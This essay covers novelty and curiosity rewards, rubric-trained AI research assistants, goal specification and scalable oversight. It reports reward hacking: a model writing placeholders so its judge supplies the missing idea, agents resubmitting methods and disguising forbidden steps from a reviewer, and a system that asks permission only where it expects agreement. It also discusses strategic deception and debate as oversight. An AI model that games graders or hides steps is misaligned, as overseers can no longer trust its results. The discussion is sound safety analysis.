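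The same thing happened with a simulated two-legged robot. Novelty search rewards it for falling over in a new way, but after a while the only new thing left is to stay upright. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for a search that rewarded distance walked.

Novelty search did badly when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the hard maze's outer walls. It solved the maze in 5 runs out of 100, and the search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 2, a difference that could easily be chance. Without those walls, robots could drive off into empty space and stop somewhere new each time without learning anything about the maze.

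The space of possible research ideas is unbounded, since anyone can produce endless strings of letters or trivial hypotheses. Lehman and Stanley suggest rewarding novelty only among candidates that meet some minimal criterion. For a research idea, the criterion might be that it fits the known data.

The success of novelty search also depends on how distance is measured. When the researchers described each robot only by how far it finished from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Under this measure, robots that finished in different parts of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal. A program that searches for research ideas would need a way to measure the distance between ideas. Liu and Zhai's tests of novelty scores suggest that the obvious measure, distance between embeddings, often misses borrowing from several papers at once.

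### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Another approach, *curiosity-driven learning*, rewards surprise. An agent (a program that acts in an environment and learns from rewards) predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its prediction error. It predicts familiar places well, so it gets more reward by going somewhere new.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curiosity-driven agents in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari video games, without rewarding them for their game scores. One version still scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of remaining bricks gets more complicated as the game goes on. Running out of lives brings back the familiar full wall, so a curious agent tries to stay alive.

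The researchers also built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Agents that received only this reward never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television whose channel the agents could change at random, learning became much slower, though some agents eventually reached the last room consistently.

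This is the *noisy TV problem*. Suppose a television shows one of 1,024 pictures, all equally likely. Even a perfect predictor needs 10 bits of information (10 yes-or-no answers) to learn which picture came up, even on the millionth viewing. An agent that has learned a corridor needs almost no information to know what it will see there, so it gets more reward by watching the television. Similarly, a system rewarded for the improbability of its text would get the most reward by printing random letters.

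Ignoring pictures the agent has seen before doesn't fully solve this. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a reward that wouldn't keep an agent watching a television that flips between a few preset images, but could trap it forever in front of one that always shows new images.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who worked on prediction-error rewards in 1990, proposed rewarding improvement instead. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, puts this in terms of data compression. The agent stores everything it has observed and looks for shorter ways to encode it. Its reward is proportional to the number of bits it saves:

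bits needed for the history before learning − bits needed for the same history after learning

The agent might be given three recordings of 1,000 binary digits each. The first is all zeros, which the agent already knows how to encode in a few bits, so it earns no reward. The second comes from coin tosses and takes about 1,000 bits to encode however long the agent studies it. The third repeats a block of 20 digits, but the agent hasn't noticed yet. When it does, it can use perhaps 40 bits to store the block and an instruction to repeat it, and it earns a reward for the 960 bits saved. After that, none of the three recordings offers any further reward.

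Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving in storage a discovery. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, replaces long records of falling objects with a short formula plus small corrections. Hall's adjustment to Newton's exponent would earn very little reward, because 2.00000016 takes at least as many digits to store as the 43 arcseconds it explains.

Learning progress is hard to turn into a working reward. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) objected that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it. Researchers are still proposing methods, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests one in a grid world where half the cells show a new random pattern on every visit.

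Even a perfect measure of novelty would depend on what the agent already knows. An agent that worked out the law of gravity today would earn the same reward as one that did so before Newton. The reward is therefore for novelty in Boden's psychological sense, and anyone who wants results that are new to the world still has to check prior art.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as *open-ended* if an observer finds the sequence of things it produces both novel and learnable.

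The observer sees the outputs in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

- **Novelty:** for every t and every later output T, there is a still later output T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability:** whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

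Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who reads another laboratory's papers in order. If, after ten papers, her error would be 5 for the twentieth paper and 8 for the thirtieth, the work is getting stranger. If her error for the twentieth falls from 5 to 2 once she has read the first nineteen, reading the earlier papers has helped her understand it.

A television showing steady random noise fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed, later pictures are no harder to predict on average than earlier ones. If somebody keeps switching the television to new, unrelated kinds of noise, it can meet the first condition but fails the second, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

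Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is watching. Suppose a system keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, an engineering student can learn from them and be surprised, and an alien who knows everything about aircraft is never surprised. Human experts found new strategies in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and improved by studying them. None of those strategies would be novel to an observer who already knew perfect play.

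A setter who uses this definition as a reward must therefore choose an observer. If she chooses the system itself, it could earn rewards for reinventing the trapezoidal rule, as Mary Tai did. She could choose an observer who knows the whole literature, but building one is at least as hard as building a good novelty check.

She would also have to decide which errors count. The student in the example pays attention to a paper's method and ignores its font. Hughes and colleagues treat this choice as the definition of what is interesting, and require the observer to make it before knowing anything about the system.

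The definition doesn't require the outputs to be true. A long series of fantasy novels could meet it by continuing to surprise readers while the earlier books helped them understand each new one. No one can confirm from a finite number of outputs that a system will stay open-ended forever, so the researchers also allow for systems that are open-ended for a limited time. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated world. Its novelty starts to level off after about a month of training.

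### Training on rubrics from published papers

Recent attempts to train language models as research assistants mostly reward something other than novelty. They use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The grader often uses a rubric that another model extracted from a published paper.

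In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans this way. For machine learning, they took 6,872 papers from two leading conferences. One language model read each paper and wrote a research goal and a rubric. A second model chose the best example from each paper and cut its rubric to ten items.

The model in training, a version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters, received only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model, which also received the rubric, graded the plans. A plan earned credit for a rubric item only if the relevant part also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The reward was the share of items for which the plan earned credit, minus a penalty if the plan ran over 750 words.

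Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. They thought the trained model's plans were sounder and would lead to better results, but preferred them only 44% of the time for clarity and 36% for feasibility. Nobody carried out the plans, and Si and colleagues' study of research ideas found that opinions can change a lot when somebody does.

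The study is good evidence that rubric rewards can improve plans, but it doesn't show that they produce new ideas. Goel and colleagues leave judgements of novelty to the researchers who set the goals, and their rubrics may even discourage it. One goal is a fully automated way to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. Its rubric gives credit for full automation, which is part of the goal, and for using trial and error, which isn't. A good plan that used another method would lose credit for the second item.

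Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, focus on rubric criteria that a model can satisfy by paraphrasing the question. They found that 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in earlier datasets could be inferred from the question alone. They reduced this share to 3.7% in their dataset of 20,000 examples by drawing each question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its methods and experimental design.

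The change makes the reward harder to earn by paraphrasing, but it also ties the rubric more closely to what one group of researchers did. After training, three small models gained about five points out of 100 on average across five sets of test questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the answers and had also written the rubrics for the new dataset, so the gains may partly reflect that model's preferences.

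*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, a paper from September 2026, describes a reward based on later literature. For each idea, a program retrieves the five most similar papers from a pool published afterwards, and a judge scores the idea against each one using a rubric for the topic. The reward is the highest of these scores plus a small bonus for resembling the nearest paper. Like Jiang's scoring, it gives little or no credit to a good idea that nobody took up.

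### How models exploit their judges

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for proposing the same idea as a real paper it hadn't seen. They chose this reward because language models are better at detecting similarity than novelty. The judge could see the research question and the real paper's abstract.

Early in training, the model learned to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." where its idea should have been. The judge filled in the missing idea itself while reasoning, found that it matched the abstract, and gave full marks. Other answers exploited the judge by being too long or too vague.

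The researchers then replaced the single judge with several copies of a language model that debate each answer. In tests on 177 examples labelled by seven experts, 85% of the original judge's rewards were correct, and all of the final version's were.

That perfect score probably overstates how good the final judge is. Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompts for the judge and checked each change on the same 177 examples, so the winning prompt's score may be partly luck. The examples also came from earlier training runs, so they may not include tricks that work only on the new judge. Better evidence for the judge is that experts also preferred the trained model's ideas to those of rival systems.

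Judges of novelty may be particularly easy to exploit. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six language models as judges, varying the prompt, the format of the ideas and whether the judge could look up related work, and found their judgements highly unstable. If a judgement changes with the format of an idea, a model in training can raise its reward by learning which format scores best.

Goel and colleagues could see this kind of problem develop because they also had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, grade the plans. The training grader's scores kept rising, but after about step 120 the stronger model's scores no longer rose with them. The plans had begun to accumulate unnecessary detail. The training grader also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while the stronger model rated them as less and less so. The experts' low ratings for feasibility suggest that the stronger model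 was right.

### Choosing the final judge

The final judge should therefore be different from the one used in training. If a second judge's errors are independent of the first's, its score for the winner of the thousand ideas will average 2.3, the idea's true quality. The drop from 4.6 is due to the first judge's error, not to unusual harshness in the second.

Giving the second judge a different name or prompt isn't enough if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the second judge would still give the winner about 3.4 on average. Two language models may well share errors, as the model judges in RQ-Bench did when they failed to mark questions down for being narrow.

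The setter also has to keep the second judge out of earlier decisions. Goel and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to select training examples and to help decide when to stop training, so its scores are not a fully independent check. They used the human experts only once, at the end. If they had asked the experts to judge twenty versions of the model and reported the best, that version's score would again have been partly luck.

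When there are too many ideas for the experts to read, the setter can use the training judge to make a shortlist for them. She should also give them some ideas chosen at random from the rest. If the experts rate the random ideas about as highly as the shortlisted ones, the training judge has been selecting for something they don't value.

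## Setting goals for general AI systems

Working on a conjecture or an enzyme is a single task, but AI companies want a general system that can take on almost any task. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that nobody will build one by the usual method of defining a test and training a program to pass it. His 2012 argument was about asking for a new explanation, whereas this one is about building something that could supply it.

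Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Programmers have improved AI by confining programs ever more tightly to a fixed goal.
2. An AGI has to be able to question its goals and choose others.
3. So no fixed, testable criterion determines which of its outputs are successful.
4. Training a program towards such a criterion removes the ability that would make it general.
5. So anyone who wants to build an AGI has to give up training towards a testable objective.

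He adds that people will recognise an AGI when they see one, but that this won't help them create it.

Chess is his main example. The tree of possible games is far too big to search in full, and he says that every improvement since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from limiting the search to branches likely to lead to a win. An AGI could also learn to win, but it could decide halfway through a game to play the most interesting move instead, or to invent a different game.

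### Testing Deutsch's steps

The first step described AI better in 2019 than it does now. Chess engines improved by narrowing their search, but language models improved largely by learning to predict a much wider range of text. The same model can play chess, discuss it or make up a variant. Its training objective is fixed and testable but doesn't confine the model to one subject. Deutsch could reply that the model still does these things only because somebody asked.

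People can be given testable tasks even though they have no fixed criterion of success themselves. No table lists what a chemist should say in answer to every remark, but her employer can still ask her for a lead-free solder and measure its melting point. The request is just as testable if she refuses it or proposes a better project. Specifying a task is different from specifying the program (or person) that will do it, and Deutsch's argument is about specifying the program. A customer who only wants solder doesn't need to know whether the system could have chosen to do something else.

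Deutsch's own account of human origins raises a problem for the fourth step. He thinks early people gained almost nothing from innovating, because progress was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. In his view, brains evolved because they helped people copy complex behaviour and so preserve their culture. If so, selection for faithful copying produced minds that can also do physics, and what shapes a mind needn't limit what it can later do.

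Deutsch would probably answer that evolution had no objective in an engineer's sense. He also thinks repeating evolution in a computer would be deeply immoral, because it would cause vast suffering and might produce another culture that suppresses new ideas for thousands of centuries. Those are serious reasons not to try it, but they don't show that it would fail.

Since 2019, systems trained on testable objectives have produced machine-checkable results that are new to the world, including GPT-6 Astra's disproof of a conjecture by Erdős. So this kind of training doesn't prevent a system from adding to knowledge, though it may still prevent one from becoming an AGI in Deutsch's sense, since people chose the problems.

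His doubt about recognising success is about partial success. He imagines a project in which a program practises on human judges over the internet until they can't tell it from a person. That would work only if a program that fools the judges for longer is closer to being a person, and he sees no reason to expect that. He told Naval that evolution can improve an animal only through small changes that each leave it alive, while an explanation can skip the intermediate steps. An engineer can propose a new kind of tailplane in one sentence, but altering the old one bit by bit would probably produce a series of aeroplanes that couldn't fly.

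Being able to recognise success helps if success isn't too rare. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts will include at least one success 95% of the time, and a person who can recognise it can keep it. If the chance is one in a trillion, that person also needs some guide to which failures are promising. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AGI, so saying that this ability won't help is too strong.

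Deutsch also asks how to test for disobedience, which he considers essential to an AGI. He imagines disobedience as a compulsory school subject, with daily lessons and perhaps extra credit for pupils who miss the exam. A pupil who disobeyed in order to pass would be doing what the school wanted. An examiner could avoid this problem by giving the system an instruction based on a mistake and seeing whether it objects. But training the system on that test might teach it to object whenever objecting earned a reward.

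### A discovery and the story behind it

Sam Altman proposed a test for AGI in which GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and "could tell you its story of how it did it", as Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if…* quotes him. Asked at a public conversation on 24 September 2025 whether such a model would count as an AGI, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

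Windows Central objected that a system could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. That would be a fair complaint about a test that looked only at the theory, but the test Deutsch had accepted also included a history. The Decoder quotes his view that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", because thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations.

A test that judges only outputs has to give identical outputs the same verdict. Suppose two systems produce the same correct theory. One chose the problem over several others, tried an approach that failed, worked out why, and changed course. The other received the problem from a physicist, along with a strong hint about which equations to try. A physicist who wants the theory should accept it from either system, but anyone judging whether either system is an AGI has to look at how it arrived at the theory.

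However, a system's account of its own work is also an output, and language models can write a plausible account of their reasoning that doesn't match what they did. The examiner would need records that the system couldn't edit, including dated drafts and failed attempts. She could also restart the system from an earlier point with one piece of evidence changed. If the account is accurate, the system should change course where the account implies it would.

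Deutsch's answer is consistent with his essay, because he was agreeing to recognise an AGI after somebody had built it. If a company rewarded its models for producing such stories, the models would soon produce good ones, and the stories would be much weaker evidence.

### What a goal can state

Someone who wants a new result can't list the successful outputs, but can state the problem, the means the system may use, the evidence it must produce, who decides whether to accept the result, and when the system must stop and ask.

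Take the red enamel on a saucepan. Cadmium compounds give enamel its brightest reds, but cadmium is poisonous. Iron oxide, the red of bricks, survives the kiln but looks too brown, and bright organic reds burn. A manufacturer could give an AI system with access to a laboratory the following goal:

| Part of the goal | What the manufacturer writes |
|---|---|
| Problem | Find a red colouring for enamel that contains no cadmium, lead, mercury or arsenic. After firing at 800 °C, it must be within 3 units of cadmium red on the CIELAB colour scale, where most people start to notice a difference at about 2. It must not be in the prior art on 1 January 2027. |
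| Permitted means | Use published work, simulations and the laboratory's own equipment. Spend no more than $200,000. Do nothing that a careful chemist would consider unsafe. |
| Evidence | Supply a recipe, samples from three separate batches, colour measurements before and after firing, the results of soaking the enamel in hot acid, and a record of every candidate tried. |
| Acceptance | An outside laboratory that has tested none of the earlier candidates follows the recipe and repeats the measurements. A patent searcher checks the prior art. |
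| Stop and ask | Ask before heating anything that could give off a poisonous gas and before any sample leaves the building. Ask if a known colouring already meets the requirements, if a candidate meets all but one, or if half the budget is gone and nothing has come close. |

The manufacturer could write the whole table without knowing whether a suitable colouring exists, because none of the entries is itself a colouring. She asks for "a red colouring" rather than a compound because a coating could also get its colour from microscopic layers, as some butterfly wings do. Without the budget, a system could search forever for something impossible. The record of failures lets her judge how much luck contributed to the successful result.

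The goal still leaves things out. The new colouring might cost more than gold, or depend on a mineral from a single mine. Dust from grinding it might damage workers' lungs. She could add a line about each of these problems, but only because she has now thought of them.

### Why gaps remain, and who fills them

Economists and lawyers have studied the same problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the ideal of a *complete contingent contract*, which sets what a worker will receive for every action in every possible situation. Hardly anyone can write such a contract. Even a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

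Contracts have some gaps because the parties didn't imagine a situation, and others because describing every situation would cost too much. Some conditions are useless in a contract because no court could check them. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later, and plan either to renegotiate or to let a third party decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that people who write rewards for AI systems face most of the same limits, so they should expect gaps even in carefully written rewards.

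A goal can also do harm by rewarding the parts of a task that are easy to measure. The two cite Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores, which gives them reason to spend time on test practice instead of creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may work better, even though it gives no incentive to raise scores. Similarly, an instrument can measure the colour of enamel in seconds, while a study of the dust might take months. The manufacturer's limit of 3 units helps because a closer match earns nothing extra.

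Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that has learned to carry boxes across an empty room. If a vase is later put in its path, the robot will knock it over, because its reward depends only on boxes. A human worker on the same terms will walk around the vase, although her contract never mentions vases, because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Courts and customs add *implied terms* to her contract.

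Replacing all this with one general instruction, such as to change as little as possible, would not be enough, because how much the vase matters depends on the situation. If the boxes held medical equipment for dying patients, nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose building AI systems that can predict which actions the surrounding community would condemn, whatever its norms are.

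That should work well for vases and fairly well for lung damage, since workplaces already have rules about dust. It will work less well for a consequence so new that no community has an opinion about it.

The instruction to stop and ask covers some of those cases and amounts to planned renegotiation. But the manufacturer shouldn't take frequent questions as a sign that the system shares her aims. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system could ask often about decisions where it expects to agree with people, and carry on without asking where it doesn't.

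### Forbidding harms that nobody has thought of

In 1928 most refrigerators used gases that were poisonous or flammable, and leaks killed people. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, looked for a gas that was neither, and found one among the compounds now known as CFCs. In 1930 Midgley demonstrated its safety to chemists by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light.

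Midgley's gas satisfied both prohibitions. He couldn't have added a third against destroying the ozone layer, because nobody knew that a refrigerant could do that. A list of forbidden outcomes can contain only harms its author has thought of, so the circularity argument applies to prohibitions as well as goals.

Being unable to list every case in advance is a harder problem for prohibitions than for goals. Someone who can't list the good answers to a task can state a condition and check each proposal against it. She can also state a condition for harm, such as "causes no serious damage", but it is harder to check. For example, one damaging effect proves that a gas is harmful, but no number of successful tests proves that it is harmless in every way. Omissions also have different consequences, since she may miss a discovery if a goal leaves out a good answer, but a harm may happen if a prohibition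 leaves it out.

She can respond with a longer list, a general principle or a requirement for prior approval.

A list is easy to apply, and everyone knows what the rules are. It also encourages people to look for what it omits. British law used to ban recreational drugs by name or chemical family, and suppliers kept selling new compounds that no entry covered.

In 2016 Parliament added a general principle that bans supplying almost anything people take for its effect on the mind, with exceptions for alcohol, caffeine, medicines and a few others. The ban covers compounds that nobody has made yet, but its meaning is open to dispute. By 2017 the courts had to decide whether laughing gas counted as an exempt medicine. An AI system given a principle like "do nothing unsafe" has to interpret it many times a day, and may read it too loosely or so strictly that it refuses harmless work.

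Requiring approval in advance can prevent a harm that nobody has predicted. In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more. By the end of 1961, doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Kelsey hadn't needed to predict them, because the company had to show that the drug was safe and was unable to do so.

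Approval is slow, however, and it delays good drugs along with bad ones. If an AI system proposes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs ten minutes to review each, the reviews will take 21 people working eight hours a day. Reviewers may also approve something whose dangers take decades to appear, as a regulator in 1930 would almost certainly have done with Midgley's gas.

The manufacturer's goal for red enamel uses all of these. It lists four forbidden elements, prohibits anything a careful chemist would consider unsafe, and requires permission before a sample leaves the building. This seems a reasonable way to divide the work, because reviewers' time is scarce and they should spend most of it on steps that nobody can undo.

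### Alignment failures with a score

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Setting goals for this research is hard because it is partly meant to prevent harms that nobody has seen yet, though some of the work is easy to score.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier work, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each trial took about half an hour on one graphics processor. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

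The score came from three to five public benchmarks per failure. On each benchmark, a method earned the fraction of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that achieved 40%, 40% and 5% would have an ordinary average of 28% but a geometric mean of 20%, the cube root of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05. If a method made no improvement on one of the benchmarks, its overall score would be zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

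To see whether the improvements were real, they used another benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model there for all ten failures. The chosen methods also did better in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 that didn't, which is better evidence that the agents didn't need help.

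The agents' goal was a safer model, so they could succeed with methods that weren't very novel. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on published work. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judge rated as novel enough, the winning method did much better in the simulated conversations for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

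A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. Other agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step to hide it from the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

All of this depended on someone having already noticed each failure and built benchmarks for it. Chen and colleagues say that for an unknown failure, the agents would have nothing to improve. They suggest training a model to forecast the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier generations. Researchers could test the model with a temporal holdout, but unprecedented kinds of failure would be the hardest to forecast and probably the most important.

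### Alignment research without a score

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a measurement improved. In normal science, they check whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is right. In conceptual research, they can't rely on experiments or proofs and mostly have to think about it. Carlsmith puts philosophy and futurism here, and notes that people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in this kind of research.

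The goal in Chen and colleagues' experiment is almost entirely to improve a measured score. An example of a conceptual question is how much we can learn from good behaviour in tests about a system that can detect when it is being tested. Experiments help with parts of that question, but someone still has to argue for what results from systems we can test imply about one we can't.

Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating the empirical work, and thinks it could then help with the rest. Automated researchers could run many experiments on how to evaluate arguments, or on whether a system that behaves well on checkable tasks also behaves well on uncheckable ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is less hopeful. Companies can judge whether they have made AI more capable by looking at revenue, but assessing alignment ultimately depends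 on human judgement, which may be wrong. If so, making AI more capable may be easier to automate than making it safe.

How much this matters depends partly on whether evaluating alignment research is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, says in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that it is. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, also thinks checking is usually easier. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, thinks people badly underestimate how hard checking can be. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says his best guess is that this difference is the main source of his disagreements with Christiano about AI.

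In *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds*, Wentworth gives the example of a portable air conditioner with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 stars. Its single hose blows hot air out of the window, which draws warm air in from outside through gaps around doors and windows. Buyers feel the cold air from the front and give it five stars. If buyers miss a flaw like that in something they use every day, Wentworth doubts they would spot a subtle flaw in a plan for controlling a powerful AI.

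Researchers closer to Christiano's view reply that they claim checking is easier than creating, not that checking is easy. A buyer who can't spot the problem with a one-hose air conditioner would find it even harder to design a better one.

Christiano told Wentworth that the gap varies from field to field. It is huge in mathematics and often in physics and computer science, small where everything rests on complicated judgements, and somewhere in between for alignment. Wentworth answered that checking is easy only in fields where researchers have found precise definitions of what they study, and that alignment researchers haven't. Christiano thought people could recognise such definitions much more easily than come up with them.

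Christiano and Wentworth may both be right. Suppose a plan takes a hundred years to devise and ten years to check. Checking is ten times easier, as Christiano would expect, but somebody who has to decide within a year still can't do it. Wentworth also argues that a single property nobody can verify is enough to cause trouble if our survival depends on it. One of his examples is whether a system is strategically deceiving people. One reply is that deception comes in many forms, and catching some of them gives evidence about the rest. This is reasonable as long as the forms people miss resemble the ones they catch.

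Anyone deciding whether to hand research over to AI needs to know whether a particular reviewer can check a particular kind of result well enough in the time she has. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks show that reviewers can sometimes do this for known failures, but nothing comparable exists yet for conceptual work.

### Letting two systems argue

Reviewers can use a second model to help them check work. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a program too long for a person to inspect. If the second model points to a line that may contain a bug, the reviewer only has to decide whether it does.

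Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei extended this idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and each tries to convince a human judge. The hope is that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the sum of 1,000 numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. The first debater states the total for each half of the list. The judge checks that the two totals add up to the claimed sum, and the second debater says which half is wrong. They split that half the same way. After about ten rounds they are arguing over a single number, and the judge looks it up. She has caught the error with only a few small additions. In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could settle many questions whose full solutions are far too long for her to read.

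Arguments about alignment may be hard to divide into steps that can be checked separately. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that a debater could build a long, flawed argument in which an honest opponent couldn't find the faulty step.

Experiments with debate have had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate answers to questions about short stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. On other tasks, such as mathematics, it wasn't consistently better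 than letting the judge answer alone. The debating judges that Salimi and colleagues built in 2026 made fewer mistakes than a single judge, but they only had to decide whether an idea matched a known paper.

These experiments all used questions with known answers so that researchers could count the judges' mistakes. Researchers could get closer to the hard case by having models debate old conceptual disputes in front of people who don't know how they were settled. They would first have to find enough settled disputes, and Carlsmith worries that conceptual research has few of them.
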